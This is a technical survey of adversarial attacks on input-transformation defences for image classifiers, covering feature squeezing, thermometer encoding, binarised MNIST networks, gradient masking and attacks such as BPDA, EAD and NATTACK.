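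The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit, with an average L2 size of 4.76, which is 23% more than binarisation alone had required. The average detector score was 0.209, below the threshold of 0.3076 that Xu and colleagues had used in an early version of the detector. On CIFAR-10, with three bits and a median filter, the attack also succeeded every time, with an average L2 size of 0.60. The altered photographs had an average score of 0.168 and the clean ones 0.225, so the attacked images were less suspicious than the originals by the detector's measure.

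Oddly, three-bit squeezing alone had required a larger average perturbation on CIFAR-10 (0.945) than the combination that includes it. An image with such a low joint score will nearly always fool the network after three-bit squeezing too, so the smallest perturbation that defeats three-bit squeezing is unlikely to be much above 0.60. The 0.945 figure probably reflects a poor search for small perturbations.

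The combination added little because it was designed for perturbations that are either faint and widespread or strong and sparse, and an attacker can choose one that is neither. For example, two neighbouring pixels turned from black to white can get past both squeezers. Binarisation leaves them white, and the median filter doesn't erase them because some windows now contain two black and two white pixels, and the filter outputs the larger of the two middle values, which is white. The attacker may need more flips than before, since the median filter removes isolated ones.

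In general, the images that beat a joint defence are those that beat all its parts at once. Adding a part helps only if it makes the nearest such image further from the original than the nearest image that beats the strongest part alone. On MNIST, it was about a quarter further away.

He et al. found the same with defences that nobody had designed to work together. They combined three published detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. To attack all three, they built a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", which it output whenever any detector flagged the image. They then searched for images that it would put in a wrong class other than "adversarial". The average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three.

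He et al. suggest that transfer explains this, because images made to fool one detector often fooled the others. But the transfer rates ranged from 18% to 96%, so transfer can't be the whole explanation. A white-box attacker doesn't need transfer, since they can minimise the sum of the penalties for all the components. He et al. did this against an ensemble of one general MNIST classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. They got unanimous wrong answers for every image. The perturbations averaged 2.50 in L2, 81% larger than a single classifier required. They call that increase slight, though it is the largest relative gain from combining defences in their study.

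A larger and more varied collection might do better. *ATHENA* (2020) concedes that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every kind of attacker, and proposes using many. Each transformation has its own classifier, trained on images transformed that way, and the classifiers vote. An attacker can still minimise a loss summed over all the classifiers, but each step takes more computation, and images that fool a majority may be further from the originals.

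### The reply from the designers

Xu and colleagues responded in the version of their paper for a 2018 security conference, after He and colleagues shared their code. They ran the attack against their own MNIST network and their newer detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundredth of the earlier one. The attack took about 20 seconds per digit. It succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong answer counted, on 44% when the target was the next digit up, and on 24% when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. They had no suitable implementation of non-local means, so they did not run the attack against their detectors for photographs.

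They also objected that the attack does not limit the size of its perturbations. An attacker with no such limit can turn any digit into any other, and some of the successful images were hard to recognise. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the targeted ones.

Clipping isn't a fair test of that budget, because the attack searched without the limit, and a search confined to 0.3 might find a better perturbation. On MNIST the conclusion is probably still right. If no pixel of a digit lies within 0.3 of the binariser's threshold, the attacker can't change the binarised copy, and the network might still give it the correct class with a probability of 0.99. In that case, any attack that makes the network misclassify the submitted image produces a score of at least 0.98, and the system raises an alarm. Many digits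 have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, so this argument doesn't certify them, but the attacker can change very little of their binarised copies.

The L2 norm is less favourable to the defence. The successful untargeted perturbations averaged 2.80 in the rerun and 4.76 in the work of He and colleagues, while the FGSM perturbations that Xu and colleagues had used to demonstrate the defence averaged 5.9. If the FGSM perturbations were small enough to test the defence, the adaptive ones are hard to dismiss as too large, at least in L2.

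Xu and colleagues then drew the binariser's threshold at random from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. The three success rates fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%. When the attacker adapted by attacking thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the rates rose to about 47%, 35% and 29%, so the random threshold was no better than the fixed one for the least likely target. The perturbations also became larger, averaging 3.63 in L2 for the untargeted attack.

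### Raising the strength of ordinary attacks

An attacker can also beat the detector without writing an attack for it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, took existing attacks, whose objectives contain no term for the detector, and turned up their settings. They used the networks and thresholds of Xu and colleagues and 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main attack, EAD, minimises

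c · f(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where t is the target class and f is

f(x′, t) = max{ maxⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ }

The Z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The function f decreases until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ, at which point the attack stops trying to widen the gap. Setting β to 0 gives Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. A positive β penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours larger changes to fewer pixels, and binarisation tends not to remove these.

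Xu and colleagues had tested with κ = 10. These are the results of raising it for untargeted attacks on the MNIST detector:

| κ | Carlini and Wagner: success | Average L2 size | EAD: success | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |

On CIFAR-10, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, while the average L2 size of its perturbations grew from 0.27 to 1.42. The success rate reached 100% at κ = 70.

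This works because a network's output probabilities barely change once one class has a large logit lead. With two classes, a lead of m gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is already 0.9985 at m = 6.5. If the wrong class keeps a lead of about 6.5 after squeezing, the score stays near or below the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so an attacker who starts with a large enough lead can evade detection even though the threshold is very low. An image made with κ = 10 can lose only about 3.5 of its lead to the squeezers before it falls below 6.5, while one made with κ = 40 can lose more than 33.

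This weakens the reply to He and colleagues. The low threshold had seemed to help limit their adaptive attack to 68% success, but EAD reached 97% without knowledge of the detector. EAD's perturbations were larger on average than the successful ones in the rerun (3.80 against 2.80 in L2), but Sharma and Chen judge by eye that the digits stay recognisable.

The objection about L∞ budgets still holds on MNIST. The successful EAD attacks changed at least one pixel almost completely, and an iterative form of FGSM needed a budget of 0.9 to reach its best success rate, which visibly spoiled the digits. On CIFAR-10, the same iterative method beat the detector on every image with a budget of 0.07. That is nearly nine times the 0.008 used by Xu and colleagues, but Sharma and Chen report little visible distortion in the photographs.

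## Thermometer encoding and attacks through a step function

Reducing a photograph to one bit per channel removes detail that the classifier needs, while keeping three or five bits leaves enough levels for an attacker to exploit. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) kept several levels per pixel but changed the form in which the network receives them.

### A pixel as a row of bits

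Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value x (in a colour image, each colour channel of each pixel) with a row of L bits. For k from 1 to L, the k-th bit is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/L, and 0 otherwise

With L = 10, the value 0.66 exceeds the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. A brighter pixel has more ones, like a rising column in a thermometer. The values 0.72 and 0.75 both become 1111111000, so the encoding removes the difference between them. With L = 2, the first bit compares the pixel with 0.5 and the second is always 0, which amounts to binarisation.

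Chen and colleagues class the method as essentially rounding, since the code holds no more information than the rounded value. But the network can use the code differently. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel by a weight w, so brightening the pixel by 0.1 always changes the result by 0.1w. With a thermometer code, each bit has its own weight, and the pixel contributes the sum of the weights of the bits that are on. If the first three weights are 2, −2 and 1, a pixel at 0.15 contributes 2, a pixel at 0.25 contributes 0, and a pixel at 0.35 contributes 1, which no single weight could produce.

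Thermometer encoding was expected to improve robustness because it lets a network respond to each pixel in steps of any height, so the network doesn't have to be linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations on their being too linear, which lets many tiny changes add up.

Thermometer encoding absorbs perturbations less well than binarisation does. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.031 in L∞, or about 8 grey levels out of 256. Ten levels give nine useful thresholds, each surrounded by a band 0.062 wide in which an attacker can flip a bit. Together they cover about 56% of the range from 0 to 1, compared with 6% for binarisation's single threshold. On a photograph with evenly spread pixel values, the attacker can therefore alter the codes of more than half the pixels.

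### The designers' results

Buckman and colleagues tested the encoding on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images. They reported that it raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, without making the networks worse on clean images. The CIFAR-10 result, which would have been a large advance, came from combining the encoding with adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues in which a network learns from adversarial examples. The encoding alone gave about 50% at ε = 0.031.

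PGD can't search over thermometer codes directly, so Buckman and colleagues built a white-box attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, the attacker lists the levels the perturbation budget allows, gives each a weight, and feeds the network the weighted mixture of their codes. If a pixel can reach both 1111110000 and 1111111000, equal weights make the seventh bit 0.5. The attacker uses gradients to shift the weights towards levels that raise the loss, gradually sharpens the mixture, and finally picks one level for each pixel. Buckman and colleagues used seven steps of this attack to make the training examples, so the 79% depends on LS-PGA being strong.

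### The gradient of a staircase

A thermometer code is flat between its thresholds, just as binarisation is. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(T(x)) is the gradient of F multiplied by the slope of the encoding T, so it is zero for every pixel not exactly on a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.5 in front of the earlier two-pixel classifier, whose score is −3a + 2b, the image (0.45, 0.9) rounds to (0, 1) and scores 2, so the system correctly answers A. The true gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged at any budget. Yet raising a by 0.05 gives (0.5, 0.9), which rounds to (1, 1) and scores −1. This adversarial input is closer than any that would exist without the defence. The plain classifier gives the original image a score of 0.45, which an L∞ attack with budget ε can lower by at most 5ε, so it withstands any budget below 0.09.

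Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a neat demonstration of how little a zero gradient proves. (He was also one of the designers of thermometer encoding.) Put the staircase

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

in front of an undefended network, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With c = 255 the staircase keeps about 8 bits of precision, which is all that most image files have anyway. The network works as before and is as easy to fool as before, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, a method that estimates a network's robustness from gradients at random points, would see only zeros and rate the network as extremely robust.

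Goodfellow uses "gradient masking" for any defence that works by making the gradient useless, whether it is too small, is too noisy or points the wrong way. At the time, some readers saw this as a strength. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives the difficulty of computing gradients as one reason thermometer encoding works as a defence.

A black-box attacker who estimates the gradient by nudging pixels has a similar problem, because with a step function the estimate depends on the size of the nudge. Moving a from 0.45 to 0.46 doesn't change the score, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the score from 2 to −1, so the estimated slope is −30.

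### Forwards through the step, backwards through a substitute

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around the step with backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. The attacker chooses a smooth function g that roughly imitates T, then repeats these steps:

1. Apply the real transformation to the current image x and run the base classifier F on T(x).
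2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to T(x). This works because it involves only F, which is an ordinary network.
3. Multiply this gradient by the slope of g at x, in place of the slope of T.
4. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the result's sign, then bring it back within the budget, as in PGD.
5. Stop if the real system now gives a wrong answer.

The simplest substitute is the identity, g(x) = x. Its slope is 1, so the third step changes nothing, and the attacker uses the approximation

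∇ₓ L(F(T(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(F(z)), evaluated at z = T(x)

This is called the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 as a way to train networks that contain step functions. It makes sense when T(x) is close to x, since T then behaves like the identity on a large enough scale.

For the image (0.45, 0.9), the attacker computes the gradient of the score at the rounded image (0, 1) and gets (−3, 2). To lower the score, the attacker raises a and lowers b by 0.1 each, which gives (0.55, 0.8). This rounds to (1, 1) and scores −1, so the system now answers B.

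The attack needs four such steps on the earlier image, (0.1, 0.9). After three, the image is (0.4, 0.6), which still rounds to (0, 1) and scores 2. The fourth step reaches (0.5, 0.5), and the score drops to −1. An attacker watching only the score would have seen no progress for three steps, but the substitute gradient pointed in the right direction throughout.

Keeping the real T in the forward direction matters. If the attacker used the identity in both directions, they would be attacking the plain classifier. At (0.4, 0.6) the plain score reaches 0 and that classifier outputs B, so the attacker would stop there, one step too early to fool the defended system. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. An inexact forward pass may also be why LS-PGA is weak, since for most of its search the network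 receives mixtures that no real pixel could produce.

A closer imitation of the step can give a better gradient. Chen and colleagues replace rounding to the levels c₁, …, cₖ with a weighted average of all the levels,

g(x) = Σₜ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

so that the nearest level counts most. Here α sets the sharpness and is unrelated to the step size. For the two levels 0 and 1, the formula reduces to an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−α(2x − 1))). With α = 10, the value they used for MNIST, its slope is about 3.9 at 0.45 and only 0.007 at 0.9. The gradient of the two-pixel score becomes roughly (−11.8, 0.01) instead of (−3, 2). It now tells the attacker that b is far from its threshold and hardly worth touching, which is valuable under an L2 budget, where a change wasted on one pixel leaves less for the other.

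Increasing α makes the curve more like the real step but flattens it away from the threshold. At α = 100 the slope at 0.45 falls to 0.009, and an attacker who kept increasing α would end up with the zero gradient they were trying to avoid.

### Thermometer encoding under BPDA

The identity can't stand in for a thermometer code, because the code turns one number into L numbers. Athalye and colleagues instead used

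g(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/L, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 and L = 10 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers the real code, 1111110000. (The published formula rounds down, which must be a slip, since it would turn every code into zeros.) The slope is 1 for each bit that is on and 0 for the rest, so the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the gradients for its on bits. This is a crude substitute, because when a pixel at 0.66 gets brighter, the first bit to change is the seventh, which contributes nothing to the gradient.

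On CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against LS-PGA with ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% with ε = 0.015, about half that budget, and to 0% with ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues found that the encoding gave no measurable improvement over a network with no defence.

For the network that also had adversarial training, they reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, so the 30% can't be credited to the encoding. In a talk on the work, Carlini (2018) said they had shown their results to the researchers who proposed the defences and had published the code.

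Adding the encoding made adversarial training worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained on examples from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, so that it never learned to resist a stronger one. If they are right, the training examples are partly to blame, and a thermometer network trained on BPDA examples might do better than 30%. The comparison doesn't show whether it would beat 47%, which it would need to do for the encoding to be worth using.

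### Searching without gradients

Even the 30% was too high. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked the same networks with a black-box search that never computes a gradient through the network. The search draws 300 samples from a normal distribution over possible inputs, transforms each one to keep it within the budget, and runs the real system on it. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the samples that came closest to fooling the system. It repeats these steps up to 600 times.

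The search works on a step function because an average over many samples changes smoothly even when the function itself jumps. Suppose the attacker draws a from a normal distribution with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.1, and keeps b at 0.9. About 31% of the samples land above the threshold, and the average score is 1.07. If the mean moves to 0.46, about 34% land above it and the average falls to 0.97. The attacker can therefore follow the slope of the average, even though the function is flat at almost every individual image.

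Li and colleagues compared NATTACK with BPDA and two older black-box attacks, ZOO and QL. ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, and QL from random samples around the current image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, with ε = 0.031.

| Network | Clean accuracy | BPDA | ZOO | QL | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
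| No defence | 95.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Thermometer encoding | 92.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 88.5% | 76.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.9% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |

With both thermometer encoding and adversarial training, an attack that succeeds on 91.2% of correctly classified images reduces accuracy to about 8%. With adversarial training alone, accuracy under attack is about 45%. The encoding therefore seems to make the model less robust, at least with the training its designers used.

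The ZOO results show that testing a defence with a single attack can mislead. ZOO fooled the undefended network almost every time and the thermometer networks never, yet BPDA and NATTACK both fooled the network with thermometer encoding alone on every image. Small differences in a black-box attack can matter too. Li and colleagues turned QL into something close to NATTACK one change at a time, and its success rate against the network with both defences rose from 42.3% to 54.7%, 83.3% and finally 90.9%. A tester who used only plain QL would have put the accuracy under attack at about 51%.

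None of this took unusual computing power. NATTACK and BPDA each needed about 30 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

### Signs of a masked gradient

A tester can often detect masking without knowing how to get around it. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack can do everything the one-step attack can, so it has probably got stuck.
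- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

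The original results for thermometer encoding should have cast doubt on LS-PGA even before BPDA was developed. With adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network had 80% accuracy under the white-box LS-PGA but 67% under a transfer attack, with examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network. The transfer attack was more effective even though it used no knowledge of the encoding.

A network with no step function can also show the signs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation. Its accuracy under PGD was 73.5% at a budget of 8/255 and 70.0% at twice that budget. PGD with an unlimited budget should have reduced accuracy to zero, but it left 4.0%. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes a gradient-free one, cut accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

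A network can also learn masking during training. In the same study, a network trained on one-step adversarial examples kept 57.0% accuracy under FGSM, but only 3.0% under PGD and 8.0% under a gradient-free attack. Training had made the gradient at the starting point misleading, which defeats one-step attacks but adds little real robustness.

These checks can give conflicting results. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, ran some of them on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Extra iterations didn't help the attacker, and a transfer attack beat the white-box one, which both suggest gradient masking. But the success rate rose with the perturbation budget, as it would without masking. They attributed this to the random first step in their version of PGD, which can move an image away from a region where the gradient is useless.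 Passing one or two of the checks therefore doesn't rule out masking.

A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues found that most adversarial examples made for one defended network did not fool another, and that transfer was especially rare to and from the adversarially trained thermometer network. Yet NATTACK, which queries its target directly, fooled that network on 91.2% of the images the network had classified correctly.

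### Where BPDA fails

BPDA takes its direction from the base classifier's slope at T(x), and that slope can be misleading. Suppose we replace the two-pixel score −3a + 2b with a − 4a² + 2b. The two formulas agree on every black-and-white image. For example, both give 2 at (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 1). Since the binariser outputs only black-and-white images, the two defended systems give the same answer for every input and are equally robust.

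But the identity substitute defeats only one of them. At (0, 1) the slope of the new score with respect to a is +1, so the attacker thinks that lowering a will lower the score. Starting from (0.45, 0.9) with a budget of 0.1, they move to (0.35, 0.8) and stay there, because the image still rounds to (0, 1). Raising a by just 0.05 would have reached the harmful image (0.5, 0.9). The S-shaped substitute fails in the same way, because its slope is positive and can't reverse the sign. Starting from a random point within the budget would help, because a would sometimes begin above the threshold. The search used by NATTACK would also help.

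Real networks take inputs with many more pixels, and errors in individual directions may partly cancel. Athalye and colleagues say that the approximate gradients are still useful when averaged over many steps, and that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients. The gap between BPDA's 76.1% success rate and NATTACK's 91.2% on the adversarially trained thermometer network suggests that the errors don't always cancel.

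The gradient may also vanish inside the base classifier, where a substitute for T has no effect. The usual loss has a gradient of

(p − y) · J

where p is the list of class probabilities, y is the same list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J describes how the logits respond to the input. A very confident network has p almost equal to y, so the product is close to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan found this in their ±1 networks, whose gradients also shrank or grew as they passed through the layers. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, one such network kept 26.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network of the same design kept none. Twenty random restarts lowered the figure only to 17.91%.

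Their remedy is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant β before computing the probabilities, which never changes which class comes first. If the correct class's logit leads by 120, a rival's probability is below 10⁻⁵², which is stored as zero in single precision. With β = 0.05, the lead shrinks to 6 and the rival's probability is about 0.0025, enough for a usable gradient. With β chosen for each network, PGD succeeded on nearly every image. An attacker facing a binariser in front of an overconfident network might need both remedies.

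BPDA gradients are even less reliable for measuring robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responded to Goodfellow's staircase example by computing CLEVER with the identity substitute. CLEVER estimates the smallest harmful change by dividing the correct class's lead by the steepest gradient it finds nearby. On 100 ImageNet photographs, reducing each colour channel to three bits lowered the average L2 score from 0.142 to 0.102 when the attacker's target was the second most likely class. The paper concluded that the reduction adds no robustness of its own.

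That conclusion is plausible for photographs, but the estimate leaves out the rounding, which absorbs some small changes and creates jumps. For the two-pixel image (0.45, 0.9), the lead after thresholding is 2 and the gradient has length √13, so the estimate is about 0.55, but the real system fails at 0.05.

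## Networks trained on binarised digits

BPDA exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding on photographs, where an attacker can alter the codes of more than half the pixels. An attacker can flip far fewer pixels in a binarised MNIST digit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can therefore flip about 47 of the 784 bits, however good the gradient is.

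The same researchers put a binariser in front of a standard convolutional network that had no adversarial training. A white-box iterated FGSM attack raised its error rate to at most 11.4%, about the same as that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

That test used one attack in one norm. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a much broader test in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They trained a convolutional network on binarised digits, so it received only black-and-white images in both training and use, and then attacked it in L∞, L2 and L0.

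### Many attacks in three norms

For comparison, Schott and colleagues attacked a network of the same design trained on ordinary digits, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Their attacks fall into four families, which need different information about the target:

- Gradient-based attacks follow the network's gradient. They include FGSM, the basic iterative method, and DeepFool, which treats the network as roughly linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Against the binarised network, these attacks used the straight-through estimator.
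- Score-based attacks run the same methods with gradients estimated from the scores, using nudges of several sizes.
- Transfer attacks scale a substitute network's perturbation to the smallest size that fools the target.
- Decision-based attacks use only the winning class. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. The Pointwise Attack scatters black and white dots over the digit until the network errs, then removes every dot it can without undoing the error.

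For each digit, the researchers kept the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found.

For the binarised network, they first shrank each perturbation. They reset changed pixels that hadn't crossed the threshold to their clean values, and moved those that had crossed back to the threshold. If an attack raised one pixel from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.2 to 0.9, the first would return to 0.2 and the second would move to 0.5, reducing its change from 0.7 to 0.3. (A pixel going from white to black has to stop just below 0.5, because 0.5 rounds up.) The shrunken perturbation produces the same binarised image as the original attack, so the network still errs. Without this step, the binarised network would have looked more robust than it is.

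This is the accuracy of each network against all the attacks together:

| Budget | Plain network | Binarised network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| L∞, 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| L2, length 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% |

Binarisation helps a great deal against L∞ perturbations but not at all against L2 perturbations. It seems to help somewhat against L0 perturbations, but the 38% figure is probably too high. That figure comes almost entirely from the Pointwise Attack, which had to change 11 pixels for the median digit, whereas the greedy search by Balkanski and colleagues usually had to change seven or fewer on a different binarised network.

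The gap between 64% and 88% in L∞ also depends on the budget of 0.3. The median digit needed a perturbation of 0.34 for both networks, so they are equally accurate at a budget of 0.34. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, compared their own binarised network with the same adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was more accurate at 0.3, with 89.72% against 74.64%, but the binarised network was more accurate at 0.35, with 64.11% against 34.88%.

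Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a perturbation budget of 0.3, and its accuracy collapses soon above that. A binarised network loses accuracy more gradually, as larger perturbations can push more pixels across the threshold. The exact figures for the binarised network are less certain, because Eykholt and colleagues mention using BPDA only against a network that combined a binariser with adversarial training. If they attacked the plain binarised network using a weaker gradient, they would have overestimated its robustness.

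### Grey pixels are cheap to flip

To flip a pixel of value v, an attacker has to move it by |v − 0.5|, so flipping a pixel near 0.5 needs only a small L2 perturbation. If ten pixels along the edge of a stroke have the value 0.4, flipping all ten needs an L2 perturbation of √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32. Flipping ten solid black pixels needs √(10 × 0.5²), or about 1.58, which is just over the budget of 1.5.

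We can estimate the cost of flipping every grey pixel in a typical digit. Eykholt and colleagues found that the grey values in MNIST are spread fairly evenly. If the 47 pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 are evenly spread too, their average squared distance from 0.5 is 0.3²/3 = 0.03, and flipping them all costs

√(47 × 0.03) ≈ 1.19

That leaves enough of the budget for three solid pixels as well. After binarisation, the 47 flips alone have an L2 norm of √47, or about 6.9, which is nearly six times as large as the change a plain network would receive.

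An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip the same 47 pixels, yet the binarised network kept 64% accuracy against that attacker and 3% against the L2 attacker. The difference may come from the few solid pixels that only the L2 attacker can flip, since it can choose the ones that do the most damage. The L∞ attacks may also have missed some harmful combinations of grey pixels, in which case 64% overestimates the network's accuracy under L∞ attack.

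Schott and colleagues also make a cleaner comparison with their own defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS has a generative model for each of the ten digits, a network trained to draw examples of that digit. It classifies an image by picking the digit whose model can reproduce the image most closely. The researchers tested ABS with and without binarising the input, using the same trained weights apart from a small correction for each class.

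| Budget | ABS | ABS with a binariser |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 per pixel | 8% | 77% |
| L2, length 1.5 | 80% | 39% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 78% | 82% |

The binariser makes ABS far more robust to L∞ perturbations and far less robust to L2 ones. Since ABS works quite differently from a convolutional network, the effect seems to come more from the binariser and the data than from the base classifier.

### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

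Schott and colleagues also report each attack separately. These are some of the results for an L2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Binarised network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 37% |
| Pointwise Attack | 71% | 71% |
| Transfer attacks | 38% | 94% |
| Basic iterative method | 11% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 11% | 91% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 5% | 90% |
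| All L2 attacks | 3% | 35% |

If tested only with the Boundary Attack, the binarised network would appear much more robust than the adversarially trained one. DeepFool alone would give the opposite ranking and overstate the adversarially trained network's robustness by more than 50 percentage points.

The Boundary Attack did little better than random noise on the binarised network. Its median perturbation was 3.3, compared with 3.4 for Gaussian noise and 0.9 for the best attacks. A likely reason is that a small random step seldom pushes the right pixel across the threshold, and a step that flips no pixels gives the attacker no information.

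*Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (Paranjape, Dubey and Gopalan, 2020) tested simple networks with binarised inputs, using only attacks that need no gradient. The Boundary Attack failed on 93.3% of 500 MNIST digits, and the researchers concluded that binarisation greatly increases resistance to decision-based attacks. But their measure puts no limit on the size of the perturbation, so such a high failure rate suggests that the search got stuck. Gaussian noise succeeded on 39.4% of the digits, but they set that result aside because the images looked noisy to a person.

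The adversarially trained network, by contrast, resists gradient attacks in L2 but is vulnerable to the Boundary Attack. Mądry and colleagues tested it in L2 with PGD and found good accuracy even at a perturbation budget of 4.5. The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples with a median perturbation of only 1.4.

### Thresholds that a network learned by itself

Part of the explanation may lie in the network's first layer, where adversarial training had produced something close to a binariser. Each filter in a convolutional layer normally combines a pixel with its neighbours. In the three filters that this network used, Mądry and colleagues found only one non-zero weight each, so each filter just makes a rescaled copy of the image. The layer then subtracts a constant and replaces negative values with zero, a step called a ReLU. The result for a pixel x is

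max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4. A black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still gives 0, so the change disappears. A white pixel that the attacker lowers from 1 to 0.7 gives 0.3 instead of 0.6, so that change gets through.

A second network with different random starting weights learned the same kind of filter. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports many one-weight filters in another MNIST network trained for L∞ robustness.

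This kind of filter has a gradient of zero below its cut-off, so a gradient attack can't detect that turning a particular black pixel white would fool the network. Under an L∞ budget of 0.3 this hardly matters, because the attacker can't raise a black pixel to a cut-off above 0.3. Under an L2 or L0 budget the attacker can, and an attack that tries changes without following the gradient may find ones that work. This would explain why the Boundary Attack did so much better than DeepFool, and why changing four pixels was enough to fool the network on the median digit.

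The explanation is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* treats the filters as a suspected cause of gradient masking, but finds no consistent relation between the number of filters in a network and the amount of masking.

Mądry and colleagues tried hand-built thresholds, which gave no protection from PGD. But the binarised networks in the other studies kept between 64% and 89% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, probably because a binariser also removes small changes to white pixels.

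Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Binary thresholding defense against adversarial attacks*, compared the inner-layer outputs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They concluded that learned thresholds were the key to the adversarially trained networks' robustness, and applied a threshold directly to the input as a defence. On MNIST they report 99.0% accuracy on clean digits and 91.2% under white-box PGD, slightly better than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, new networks trained on binarised images were less robust than adversarially trained ones.

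The abstract gives the 91.2% accuracy under PGD but not the perturbation budget or how PGD got a gradient through the threshold, both of which affect what the figure means. The comparison with adversarial training suggests the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The threshold's true gradient is zero, and PGD using it would probably have left accuracy close to 99%. The attack may therefore have used a substitute gradient or targeted the network without its threshold. The second would make it a fixed attack.

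If the budget was 0.3, the 91.2% is the highest of four accuracy measurements on binarised MNIST networks. The others are 88.6% in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 74.64% from Eykholt and colleagues and 64% from Schott and colleagues. The networks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the lowest comes from the widest range of attacks. In that study, no single L∞ attack brought accuracy below 67%, so a result from PGD alone is best treated as a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack.

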